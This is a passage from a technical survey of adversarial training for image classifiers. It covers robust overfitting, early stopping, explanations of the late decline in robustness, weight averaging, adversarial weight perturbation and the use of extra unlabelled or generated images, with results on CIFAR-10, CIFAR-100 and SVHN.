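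Larger networks also lose robustness late in training. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network lowered its best robust error to 41.8% and its final robust error to 48.8%, still a gap of seven points. Rice and colleagues also tried gentler learning-rate schedules: a linear decline, a cosine curve, a rise followed by a fall, and a series of small drops spread over 500 epochs. Robustness eventually declined under all of them, and none reached as low a best robust error as the abrupt drop.

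### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to use a checkpoint saved before robustness falls. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them with PGD during training, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on them. Attacking 1,000 images with ten PGD steps after every epoch adds about 2% to the computation.

The held-out images are necessary because the fall in robustness does not appear on the training images. Catastrophic overfitting is different because a stronger attack on the training images usually reveals it.

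With a ResNet-18, the checkpoint chosen this way had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint in the run, which was chosen using the test set. A thousand images are therefore enough to find a checkpoint almost as robust as the best one without using the test set.

### The comparison with TRADES

Rice and colleagues then applied early stopping to plain PGD training. The best checkpoint had a robust error of 42.3% under a 20-step attack, compared with the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues had published for TRADES under the same attack with a slightly deeper network.

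TRADES already benefited from early stopping. Its public code drops the learning rate at epoch 75 and ends training one epoch later, almost exactly when robust accuracy peaks. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of a full schedule, its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6%. Under their own, slightly stronger attack, plain PGD training still had lower robust error than TRADES, at 43.2% against 45.0%. They chose the best checkpoints on the test set, but did so for both methods.

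They also concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the gains that newer algorithms had claimed over PGD training. For TRADES, later tests with AutoAttack mostly support this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, used validation images to choose every checkpoint. On CIFAR-10, with a WRN-34-10, they measured a robust accuracy of 52.76% for TRADES and 51.94% for plain PGD training. On CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-18, plain PGD training was ahead by 24.84% to 24.21%. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, found TRADES 1.3 points ahead on CIFAR-10 and slightly behind on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. In these tests, TRADES keeps about one point of its original 9.6-point lead, and only on CIFAR-10.

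### Remedies that did not beat it

Rice and colleagues also tried the standard methods for reducing overfitting. L1 and L2 regularisation penalise large weights. Cutout blanks out a square patch of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. These are robust errors for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the best setting found for each method.

| Remedy | Best checkpoint | End of training |
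|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on 1,000 images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| L1 regularisation | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| L2 regularisation | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

(The paper also gives 51.4% for the final L2 figure, but the gap it reports is consistent with 55.2%.) Weak regularisation left the overfitting in place, while strong regularisation removed it by constraining the network so much that it did badly on both training and test images. Combining these four remedies with early stopping gained almost nothing over early stopping alone.

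Unlabelled data was the exception. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, the best checkpoint improved by more than six points. The final robust error was high because it was unstable, varying across a range of nearly ten points from epoch to epoch even after training had converged, so early stopping was still useful for picking a good epoch. The gain fits a theoretical result, cited in *Does Order Matter* (2026), that robust learning can need significantly more labelled data than ordinary learning even when the data are simple.

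*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) overturned the earlier verdict on augmentation. It reported clear gains from cutout, mixup and similar methods when they were combined with weight averaging. The experiments still used early stopping, based on a 40-step attack on 1,024 held-out images.

### Memorised labels

Robustness falls late in adversarial training, but a similar decline hardly ever happens in ordinary training. One difference is that an attack pushes an image towards another class, while the training loss still penalises anything less than full confidence in the original label. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that full confidence is wrong for images that already lie close to a class boundary. Late in training the network memorises those labels anyway, which makes it less robust on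 new images.

Dong, Xu and colleagues had two pieces of evidence. Robust overfitting disappeared when they trained with a small radius, at which the attack distorts images less. The hard images were also largely the same for different networks. When they ranked the training images by adversarial loss in two independently trained networks, the rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, so more than 92% of image pairs were in the same order in both.

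In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) describe this problem as a form of label noise. If an attack changes an image so much that the original label would be right only 90% of the time, keeping that label for every such image is like mislabelling a tenth of them. To separate this effect from the rest of adversarial training, they perturbed 5,000 training images once with an attack of radius 16/255, then trained a new network on these fixed images in the ordinary way, and it clearly overfitted. When they used random noise instead, with a radius of 80/255 so that test error would be comparable, the network didn't overfit. So altering images causes the problem only if the alteration pushes them towards another class.

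Memorising labels could also explain why clean accuracy holds up. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), networks that fitted deliberately wrong labels became much more vulnerable to PGD, but their clean test error rose far more slowly. Stopping early avoided much of the damage.

Softer labels reduce the decline. Dong, Liu and Shang mixed the original label with the predictions of a network they had already adversarially trained. The gap in AutoAttack accuracy between the best and last checkpoints shrank from 5.93 points to 0.25, and the best checkpoint improved from 47.35% to 49.05%. This is good evidence that labels matter, though soft labels could also help for other reasons.

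### Hard images or easy ones?

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, tested whether hard images cause the decline by removing images with a large adversarial loss from a ResNet-18's training at epoch 100. Robust accuracy still fell. It did not fall when they instead excluded, from the start of training, images with a small loss. They attribute the decline to images that the attack can no longer make difficult, and found that most of the harm came from images whose loss became small only after epoch 100.

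*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that after the first learning-rate drop, more than 40% of the training set had an adversarial loss below 0.5, meaning the model gave the correct class a probability above 61% even under attack. The share was about 20% with a method from Yu and colleagues that perturbs the weights to raise small losses.

The first of these removal experiments is evidence against the memorisation account, though removing images also leaves less data, which could itself cause overfitting. The second is easier to reconcile with that account. It drops every image whose loss falls below a threshold, so a hard image drops out as soon as the network starts to fit it, and the network can't memorise it thoroughly. The experiment shows that fitting images too closely does harm, but not that the images were easy to begin with.

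Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, again attribute the fall in robustness to hard images, but define them more strictly. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and examined each network at its peak robustness. All 60 ResNet-18s failed on the same 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images. The much larger WRN-34-10s all failed on only 1,559, so most of the 5,217 aren't simply mislabelled or corrupt. The smaller network seems unable to represent the features that would identify them robustly.

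Lee and Chung analysed the effect of training on these images in a simplified two-layer network that, by assumption, cannot use their relevant feature. If training requires confident predictions for them, the network can produce these only by memorising random noise in each image, and this noise eventually outweighs the real signal. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but it fits a puzzling result from distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher network's predicted probabilities. A more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student. Lee and Chung found that the teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images strongly indicated the student's robustness, and that teachers that were confident about these images made overfitting worse.

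The number of such images can't be the whole explanation. The WRN-34-10 has less than a third as many as the ResNet-18, but in Wang and colleagues' tests its AutoAttack accuracy under plain PGD training fell slightly more after the peak, by 6.1 points compared with 5.2. A larger network probably memorises what is left more completely.

### Sharp minima

Another explanation concerns the weights rather than the images. A network is in a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely raise the loss, and in a sharp one if they raise it a lot. The loss varies with the weights in a slightly different way on test images than on training images, so weights at a sharp minimum of the training loss can have a high test loss.

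Stutz and colleagues measured flatness by perturbing the weights, running a fresh attack on the perturbed network, and recording how much the robust loss rose. Flatness decreased as the network overfit, so early stopping in effect selects a flatter minimum. Across many variants of adversarial training, flatter networks also tended to have a lower robust loss.

They had to design the measure carefully. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a common measure of curvature, was 1,990 for their baseline network, but rescaling the weights changed it to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness. Plots of the loss surface were also misleading, since some changes that improved robustness made the minimum look sharper.

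Sharpness is more useful for describing robust overfitting than for explaining it. It rises as robustness falls, but this leaves open why adversarial training moves towards sharp minima. The network may end up in a sharp minimum because it has memorised difficult images.

### A game that loses its balance

Wang and colleagues treat adversarial training as a game between an attacker and a trainer, who balance each other while the learning rate is high. After the learning rate drops, the trainer can make finer adjustments and memorise the attacker's changes to individual training images.

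Suppose an attack adds faint patterns that the network associates with dogs to a training photograph of a cat. Before the drop, the network can't fit the image and labels it a dog. Afterwards it memorises the image as a cat, and learns to treat the dog patterns as evidence for "cat". This makes a test photograph of a dog easier to attack, because adding more dog patterns now pushes the prediction towards "cat".

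Wang and colleagues tested this account's predictions. They collected attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60. Later checkpoints classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly without a learning-rate drop, but most of them correctly with one. If the network had often misclassified training images of class A as class B before the drop, it also became more likely to misclassify test images of class B as class A afterward. This correlation grew steadily after the drop and stayed near zero without one. Sharpness or noisy labels alone would not obviously cause errors in the reverse direction.

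A larger drop in the learning rate made the overfitting worse. So did a larger radius, up to about 10/255, beyond which the overfitting became milder. Dong, Liu and Shang expect label noise to grow with the radius, so the milder overfitting at larger radii fits the game account better. It doesn't rule out label noise, though, because a network has to be able to fit its training images to memorise their labels.

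Wang and colleagues saw no robust overfitting in runs without a learning-rate drop, but this seems to depend on the length and settings of the run. Dong, Liu and Shang kept the learning rate fixed and still found robust overfitting in a WRN-28-5, followed by a second improvement after about 1,000 epochs. On SVHN, where Rice and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.01, robustness began to fall before any drop. A low learning rate therefore seems to speed up memorisation, but robust overfitting doesn't require a sudden drop. The experiment with fixed adversarial images also shows that a network can overfit to adversarial images that don't change in response to it, though the experiment used a small dataset and twice the usual radius.

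### Features that classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied which features the network stops using. Some features are shared by several classes. Wheels, for example, help to separate automobiles and trucks from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, but they also raise the "truck" score of an automobile. Once the training loss is low, reducing that score is one of the few ways left to lower it further, so the network stops using the shared feature and relies on features that only one class has.

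To measure this, they recorded how much each internal feature contributed to the correct class's score on attacked test images, then compared these contributions between classes. In a ResNet-18, the overlap between classes grew until robustness peaked at epoch 108, and had shrunk markedly by epoch 200. This decline was larger at larger training radii. The overlap changed little with distillation, which makes sense because a soft label can give "truck" some probability on an image of an automobile.

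This is also a correlation, and it is compatible with memorisation, since a network that memorises its training images relies less on general features. The accounts agree that the network keeps lowering its training loss in ways that don't carry over to new images, but they differ on which images are responsible and whether the attacker's response matters. Lin criticises the wider field for keeping explanations and remedies for robust and catastrophic overfitting isolated from each other.

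### What early stopping gives up

Early stopping keeps the best robustness the run reached, but clean accuracy often peaks later. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. As a remedy, Dong, Xu and colleagues proposed temporal ensembling, which penalises predictions that move away from a running average of the network's earlier predictions for the same image. Wang and colleagues' method, ReBAT, uses a smaller learning-rate drop and keeps the network's predictions close to those of its averaged weights.

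| Training | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.51% | 42.31% | 81.61% | 84.67% |
| TRADES | 48.09% | 46.40% | 80.45% | 82.89% |
| PGD with temporal ensembling | 50.12% | 49.09% | 82.04% | 82.59% |
| ReBAT | 51.13% | 51.22% | 81.86% | 81.91% |

With plain PGD training, stopping at the robust peak preserves 5.2 points of robust accuracy but gives up 3.1 points of clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues found a smaller loss of clean accuracy, 1.25 points, for plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, and in their TRADES run the robust checkpoint was slightly better on clean images as well.

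Early stopping also leaves training time unused. In the run by Wei and colleagues, the best network came from epoch 108 of 200, so the last 92 epochs brought no improvement. Methods that slow the overfitting can use that time and reach a higher peak. The best checkpoint with temporal ensembling beats early-stopped PGD training by 2.6 points, and the best with ReBAT beats it by 3.6. When Wang and colleagues combined ReBAT with an augmentation that pastes part of one image into another, and trained for 500 epochs instead of 200, final AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.22% to 51.32%.

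## What does weight averaging add?

Early stopping keeps only one checkpoint from a training run. Weight averaging merges the weights from many points in the run into a single network, and in most tests this adds one to two percentage points of robust accuracy on top of early stopping.

### The running average

The usual form is an exponential moving average (EMA). After each update of the network, the training code also updates a second copy of the weights:

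average ← τ × average + (1 − τ) × current weights

The decay rate τ is slightly below 1. With τ = 0.995, each update's weights initially make up 0.5% of the average, and that share shrinks by 0.5% of its current value with every later update. The average therefore spans about 200 updates (1 / 0.005). The latest 200 make up 63% of it, and the latest 1,000 more than 99%. If one weight alternates between 0.9 and 1.1 with each update, its average eventually settles to within 0.001 of 1.0.

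With 128 images per batch, 200 updates cover 25,600 images, or about half a pass through CIFAR-10, while with 1,024 per batch they cover about four passes. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines τ per 1,024 images and uses √0.995 for batches of 512.

The average replaces the current weights only when the network is evaluated. During training, PGD attacks the current weights and the gradient updates them.

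Updating the average takes one small sum per weight per update, which is negligible compared with the eleven forward and backward passes of ten-step PGD training. The second copy of a WRN-28-10 takes about 146 megabytes in single precision. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) estimated the extra memory at around 10% even for large networks, because activations use far more memory than weights.

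Batch normalisation layers collect their means and variances from the current network during training, but the averaged network produces slightly different activations. After training, Izmailov and colleagues run the training images through the averaged network once to collect new statistics. Code that keeps an exponential average often skips this pass and either averages the stored statistics along with the weights or copies them from the current network.

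### Stochastic weight averaging and ensembles

Izmailov and colleagues' own method, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), differs a little from an EMA. It starts averaging late, typically after about 75% of the usual training. After that, the learning rate stays fairly high, or repeatedly drops and jumps back up, so that the weights keep moving. SWA takes one copy of the weights per epoch or per cycle, and all copies count equally. An EMA starts early, uses the run's existing learning-rate schedule, and counts recent weights more.

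In ordinary training, stochastic weight averaging (SWA) raised a WRN-28-10's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 80.82% to 81.46% with no extra epochs, while an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights over a run with a decaying learning rate did about as well as no averaging. An EMA does help in adversarial training, so its gain there needs a separate explanation.

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks instead of their weights, so it must run all of them on each test image. The two kinds of average nearly agree when the networks are close together. If each network's weights are the average plus a small difference Δ, then to first order its prediction is the averaged network's prediction plus a term proportional to Δ. The differences add up to zero, so these terms cancel in the ensemble, and its prediction differs from the averaged network's only by a term of order Δ². Izmailov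 and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-100. Successive networks in one run gave the same label to at most 87.33% of test images, but the averaged network agreed with the ensemble on 95.26%. The argument fails for networks trained from different random starts, because their weights are far apart.

### What the ablations show

Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with plain PGD training and early stopping, varying only the decay rate. They then repeated the experiment with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier. These are some of their robust accuracies at 8/255, under a mixture of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack.

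| Decay rate τ | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 0.95 | 50.46% | 58.12% |
| 0.9875 | 51.45% | 58.33% |
| 0.995 | 52.10% | 59.14% |
| 0.9975 | 52.31% | 58.19% |
| 0.999 | 52.21% | 57.16% |

Averaging weights over a short window has no effect. On CIFAR-10 alone, any decay rate τ of 0.995 or higher adds 1.3 to 1.5 points, slightly more than the 1.1 points that TRADES added in the same set-up. This gain is fairly reliable, since the baseline's standard deviation over ten runs was 0.23 points. The 0.73-point gain with extra data is less reliable because it comes from the best of nine decay rates. The next rate up is worse than no averaging, and τ = 0.999 loses 1.25 points.

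Weight averaging also makes early stopping easier, because the peak in accuracy is harder to miss. Gowal and colleagues saw the higher accuracy last for about 25 epochs.

Wu and colleagues tested averaging with τ = 0.995 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, using a ResNet-18 and a WRN-34-10 on each. AutoAttack accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.0 points in all six cases. Changes in clean accuracy ranged from a 2.3-point drop to a 4.1-point gain. The six-point gain in the FastAT benchmark looks like an outlier by comparison, and the benchmark's PGD network without averaging was unusually weak for a ResNet-18.

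At about the same time, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* that averaging helps adversarial training. They combined SWA with distillation from previously trained networks. Across five datasets, two norms and three training methods, the combination raised robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points. Most of the clean gain probably came from the distillation, because averaging alone had no consistent effect on clean accuracy in Wu and colleagues' tests.

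### Less noise, or a flatter minimum?

One explanation is that averaging removes noise. Each update follows the gradient of a single batch, so the weights jitter around a good solution. Izmailov and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100 without ever lowering the learning rate. The individual networks were about 65% accurate. Averaging the weights from epoch 140 to epoch 300 gave 81.7% accuracy, better than the conventionally trained network.

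Lowering the learning rate also removes noise, and *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) suggests that averaging may substitute for this. In adversarial training, lowering the learning rate speeds up robust overfitting, but averaging can remove the noise while the rate is still high. This fits Gowal and colleagues' observation that the averaged network reached about 50% accuracy under 40-step PGD early in training. It may also explain why an EMA helps adversarial training when it hardly helped ordinary training, where the learning rate can fall for as long as necessary.

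The other explanation is that averaging moves the weights to a flatter part of the loss surface. Izmailov and colleagues found that ordinary training ends near the edge of a broad region of good weights, where the loss rises steeply on one side. The averaged weights lie nearer the middle. They had slightly higher training loss but lower test error, which fits the earlier argument about sharp minima. The two explanations overlap, since removing the jitter moves the weights towards the middle.

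In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), Wu, Xia and Wang looked for the same link in adversarial training. They found that the loss surface became sharper as the network overfitted, as Stutz and colleagues also found later. TRADES, MART, extra data and early stopping all gave flatter surfaces and smaller gaps between training and test robustness than plain PGD training run to the end.

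But a network can have a small gap without being highly robust. The early-stopped network had the flattest loss surface but was not the most robust on test images, because it had reached only 60% robust accuracy on its training images, 20 points less than at the end of the run. Stutz and colleagues' warning about plots of the loss surface applies to this evidence too.

Weight averaging also helps when there is no overfitting. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 extra images, robustness no longer declined late in training, and the averaged network was still more robust than the network with the latest weights. Without the extra images, the averaged network also lost robustness after the learning rate fell, as overfitted weights gradually replaced earlier ones in the average.

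### Why augmentation needs averaging

Earlier studies had found that stronger augmentation slowed robust overfitting without raising the best robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues suspected that adding weight averaging would raise it. An ensemble works best when its members are equally good and make different mistakes. When robustness declines more slowly, networks from different epochs stay closer in quality, so an average over many epochs includes fewer weak ones.

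The paper compares the standard augmentation, which pads each image by four pixels and takes a random crop, with CutMix, which replaces a rectangle of one image with the same area of another. The table gives robust accuracy for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, trained with TRADES and early stopping. The middle column shows the accuracy from averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks. The single-network figure for CutMix is calculated from the 3.82-point gain the paper reports for the pair.

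| Augmentation | One network | Two networks, predictions averaged | One network, weights averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad and crop | 53.66% | 55.69% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | 52.53% | 56.35% | 57.50% |

On its own, CutMix slightly lowers robust accuracy. With averaging it is three points ahead, and the single averaged network beats the pair.

The networks in the CutMix average support this idea. Three snapshots from one run had almost the same robust accuracy, yet on the 10,000 test images each made about 888 errors that neither of the others made. Longer averages also kept helping with CutMix, whereas with pad and crop the best decay rate was 0.9925 and longer averages did worse.

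One of Rebuffi and colleagues' own results shows that averaging doesn't simply help more as overfitting shrinks. With no augmentation, where overfitting should be worst, averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.27% to 49.74%, the largest gain of the three. Perhaps robustness peaks so briefly in that setting that a single checkpoint captures the peak poorly.

Some augmentations help more than others. Mixup, which blends whole images, gained only 0.91 points over pad and crop when both used averaging, and worked best when the blend stayed close to one of the originals. CutMix and cutout worked best with large patches of about 20 by 20 pixels, more than a third of the image. The paper speculates that blending destroys fine detail that a robust network needs, while cutting and pasting preserves it inside each patch. CutMix gained 2.9 points for a WRN-70-16 and 1.8 for a ResNet-18, but it also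 lowered the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 2.6 points. On SVHN it gained only half a point, since its photographs often contain several digits and a pasted patch can confuse the label.

### Perturbing the weights

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the method that Wu, Xia and Wang proposed, aims for flatness directly. To the worst-case change in each image it adds a small worst-case change v in the weights:

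min over w of max over v of the adversarial loss at w + v

In each layer, v may be at most γ times as large as the weights, with γ around 0.005. The limit is relative because, in a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged.

An update goes as follows.

1. Run PGD on the images as usual.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch's loss with respect to the weights, and take one step uphill, to w + v.
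3. Compute the gradient again at w + v, on the same perturbed images.
4. Take v away and apply that gradient to the original weights w.

Suppose a change of v in the weight gives a loss of 50 × v² at a sharp minimum and 0.05 + 2 × v² at a flat one. The sharp minimum is better under plain training, because its loss is 0 rather than 0.05. If v can reach 0.05, the worst-case loss is 0.125 at the sharp minimum and 0.055 at the flat one, so the flat minimum is better.

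Step 2 adds one forward and backward pass to the eleven that ten-step PGD already needs, about 9% more. Measured training time rose by about 8%. Taking more steps on the weights made almost no difference.

For a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, AWP raised the best checkpoint's AutoAttack accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% with plain PGD training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES. AWP also nearly stopped the decline in accuracy late in training. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD fell from 27.22% at its best to 20.82% at the end without AWP, but only from 30.71% to 30.28% with it.

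It is doubtful how much of this is due to flatness. Random changes to the weights, as large as the weights themselves, produced a surface about as flat as AWP's, but they made the network so hard to train that its test robustness fell. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found a similar limit for AWP itself. Small perturbations raised the best robust accuracy somewhat and large ones lowered it significantly, which the paper explains by the network using capacity to resist changes to its weights. It attributes AWP's gain mainly to suppressing robust overfitting. On this reading, flatness is useful up to a point, but pursuing it for its own sake reduces robustness.

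### Learning from the average

The averaged network is usually a better classifier than the network in training, so it can also serve as a teacher. In annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR), Wu and colleagues replace each hard label with a mixture of the original label and the averaged network's prediction for the clean image. This addresses overconfident labels, which are a cause of robust overfitting according to several accounts, and it needs no separately trained teacher.

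Suppose the weight-averaged model gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for the rest. If ADR mixes 0.8 of this prediction with 0.2 of the true label, the new label is 0.6 cat, 0.32 dog and 0.08 other. If the averaged model wrongly gives dog 0.6 and cat 0.3, ADR lowers the prediction's share by the difference, to 0.5. The new label is then 0.65 cat, 0.3 dog and 0.05 other, so the correct class still has the highest probability. The prediction's share rises during training, from 0.7 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10, as the averaged model becomes more reliable. Over the same period, a falling temperature makes the model's predictions less uniform.

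With plain PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ADR alone raised the best AutoAttack accuracy from 48.81% to 50.38% and the final accuracy from 43.19% to 47.18%. The next table shows how the methods combine in Wu and colleagues' tests. All figures are AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255.

| Dataset and network | PGD | Averaging | Averaging, AWP | Averaging, ADR | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
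| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.81% | 49.93% | 50.72% | 50.85% | 51.18% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 52.12% | 53.97% | 55.01% | 54.10% | 55.26% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.95% | 26.27% | 27.36% | 27.51% | 28.50% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 28.45% | 30.22% | 30.73% | 30.46% | 31.60% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 18.06% | 19.30% | 19.58% | 20.23% | 20.12% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WRN-34-10 | 20.76% | 22.77% | 23.22% | 23.01% | 23.33% |

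Averaging requires the least computation of the three methods and accounts for about half or more of the total gain in most rows. AWP adds another 0.3 to 1.1 points, so its benefit overlaps with that of averaging, but the two are not interchangeable. ADR adds about a point to an averaged ResNet-18 and only 0.1 to 0.2 to an averaged WRN-34-10. Wu and colleagues kept the ResNet-18 settings for the larger network, and better settings might narrow that difference.

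### When images are plentiful

Much of this evidence comes from networks that see the same 50,000 images a hundred times or more. With enough synthetic images, a network sees each one only once. As with the improved KL loss, any gain that weight averaging gets from reducing overfitting should then disappear.

With 500,000 extra images, weight averaging added at most 0.73 points, about half its gain on CIFAR-10 alone. AWP's gain with TRADES shrank more, from 3.1 points without the extra images to 0.5 with them. These experiments come closer to the single-pass case but don't test it, because training still used each extra image about 20 times in Gowal and colleagues' runs.

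The two accounts of averaging predict different results when training makes a single pass over fresh data. If averaging mainly removes noise, slowly lowering the learning rate to zero could do the same job, because overfitting would not interfere. If averaging works as an ensemble, it should work well in this setting, because successive networks would stay equally robust while still making different errors. Based on the 500,000-image results, a gain of somewhat under a point is a reasonable guess. Comparing the averaged and final weights of one single-pass run would settle the question with little extra computation, provided the learning rate had fallen to zero by the end.

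## Why does extra data help, and where does it come from?

PGD training can make a network robust on nearly all of its training images while about half of the attacked test images still fool it. Early stopping and weight averaging narrow this gap a little, and more training images narrow it much more. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gave a theoretical reason to expect more data to help. In some simple problems, learning a robust classifier takes many more examples than learning an accurate one, whatever the learning algorithm.

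### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Their main problem has two classes and inputs with d coordinates. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input x drawn from a Gaussian centred at y × θ with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The learner doesn't know θ, a vector of length √d, so a typical coordinate of θ has size about 1. The noise level σ is a constant times the fourth root of d, so in high dimensions the noise in any one coordinate is much larger than the signal.

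A single labelled example still gives an accurate linear classifier, which uses y × x as its weights and predicts the sign of the score. Suppose d is a million, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 16. Each weight is then the matching coordinate of θ plus noise of typical size 16. For a new input from the positive class, the signal adds about 1 to the score per coordinate, or 1,000,000 in all. The noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in the new input, so their products mostly cancel, and the score varies by only about 260,000 around that total and almost never falls below zero.

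An attacker who can move each coordinate by up to 0.25 pushes each one against its weight, including the noise in that weight, so the effects add up instead of cancelling. As with the two-input classifier from the FGSM explanation, the score falls by epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 12.8 million here, so the attack lowers the score by 3.2 million, which flips the predicted label. Averaging 100 labelled examples would cut the noise in each weight to 1.6 and the sum to about 1.5 million. The attack would then lower the score by about 380,000, which is too little to change the label.

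In general, a constant times epsilon² × √d examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that with fewer than a constant times epsilon² × √d / log d examples, any algorithm has an expected robust error of at least about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

In this proof, θ is random, with each coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the most anyone can know about a new input is that it comes from a Gaussian centred at some point z if it is positive, or from the same Gaussian centred at −z if it is negative. With few examples, z is close to the origin. Its coordinates have a typical size of √(n / (σ² + n)), and the largest is roughly √(2 log d) times that. If the largest is below epsilon, the attacker can subtract z from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution,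 so no classifier can tell them apart. Because σ² grows in proportion to √d, the number of examples needed to prevent this does too, apart from a logarithmic factor.

Photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution, and a second model in the same paper shows that the amount of data needed for robustness depends heavily on the distribution. If every coordinate is either +1 or −1, rounding each one to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is enough for robustness as well. MNIST resembles this model, and adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed there. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Among real photographs, SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, matched the theory most closely. Its clean accuracy levelled off with significantly fewer images than its robust accuracy did.

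### Photographs without labels

Labelling images is expensive, so it matters whether the extra examples need labels. Two groups independently showed that, in the Gaussian model, they mostly don't. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, proved that one labelled example is enough if the learner also has a constant times epsilon² × √d unlabelled ones. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved a similar result. A classifier learned from very few labels is already accurate when nobody attacks it, so it can label the remaining examples. Averaging over all of them then removes the noise the attacker was exploiting. Some of the guessed labels are wrong, but they mainly weaken the signal without reversing it.

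Carmon and colleagues turned this into a procedure for neural networks, robust self-training.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Give every unlabelled image a pseudo-label, which is the class this classifier predicts for it.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets of images, using the TRADES loss.

Carmon and colleagues took their unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the dataset of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset. Most of the other images don't belong to any of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the team trained a classifier with an eleventh class for irrelevant images. They used its scores to select 50,000 images for each of the ten real classes, and left out any that were close to a CIFAR-10 test image.

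With these 500,000 images, a WRN-28-10 reached 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack tried, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary training on the same images gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness, so the images improve robustness only when training includes an attack.

Both groups also measured how much robust accuracy was lost without the true labels. SVHN comes with 531,000 extra training images that have true labels. Carmon and colleagues added these to the 73,000 core images and tested at a radius of 4/255. Robust accuracy rose from 75.3% to 86.0% with pseudo-labels and to 86.4% with the true ones. Uesato and colleagues kept only 4,000 of CIFAR-10's labels. Training on those images alone gave 32.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. Adding up to 32,000 images without their labels raised it to 54.1%,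 and a network trained with all the labels reached 55.5%.

Irrelevant images do more harm. In the Gaussian model, if only half of the unlabelled inputs are relevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant inputs as before, or four times as many inputs in total. Real networks tolerated irrelevant images fairly well, and Carmon and colleagues still saw noticeable gains when half of their extra images were picked at random from the collection. They also saw diminishing returns, with 100,000 images giving roughly half the benefit of 500,000.

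The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew the dataset because it contained offensive images. By then, many of the most robust networks depended on it for extra training data. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) showed that generated images could replace it.

### Images from a generator

Gowal and colleagues used image generators trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They drew a million new images from each generator and gave them pseudo-labels with an ordinary classifier, also trained only on CIFAR-10. Each training batch mixed real and generated images in a fixed proportion, which they tuned for each generator.

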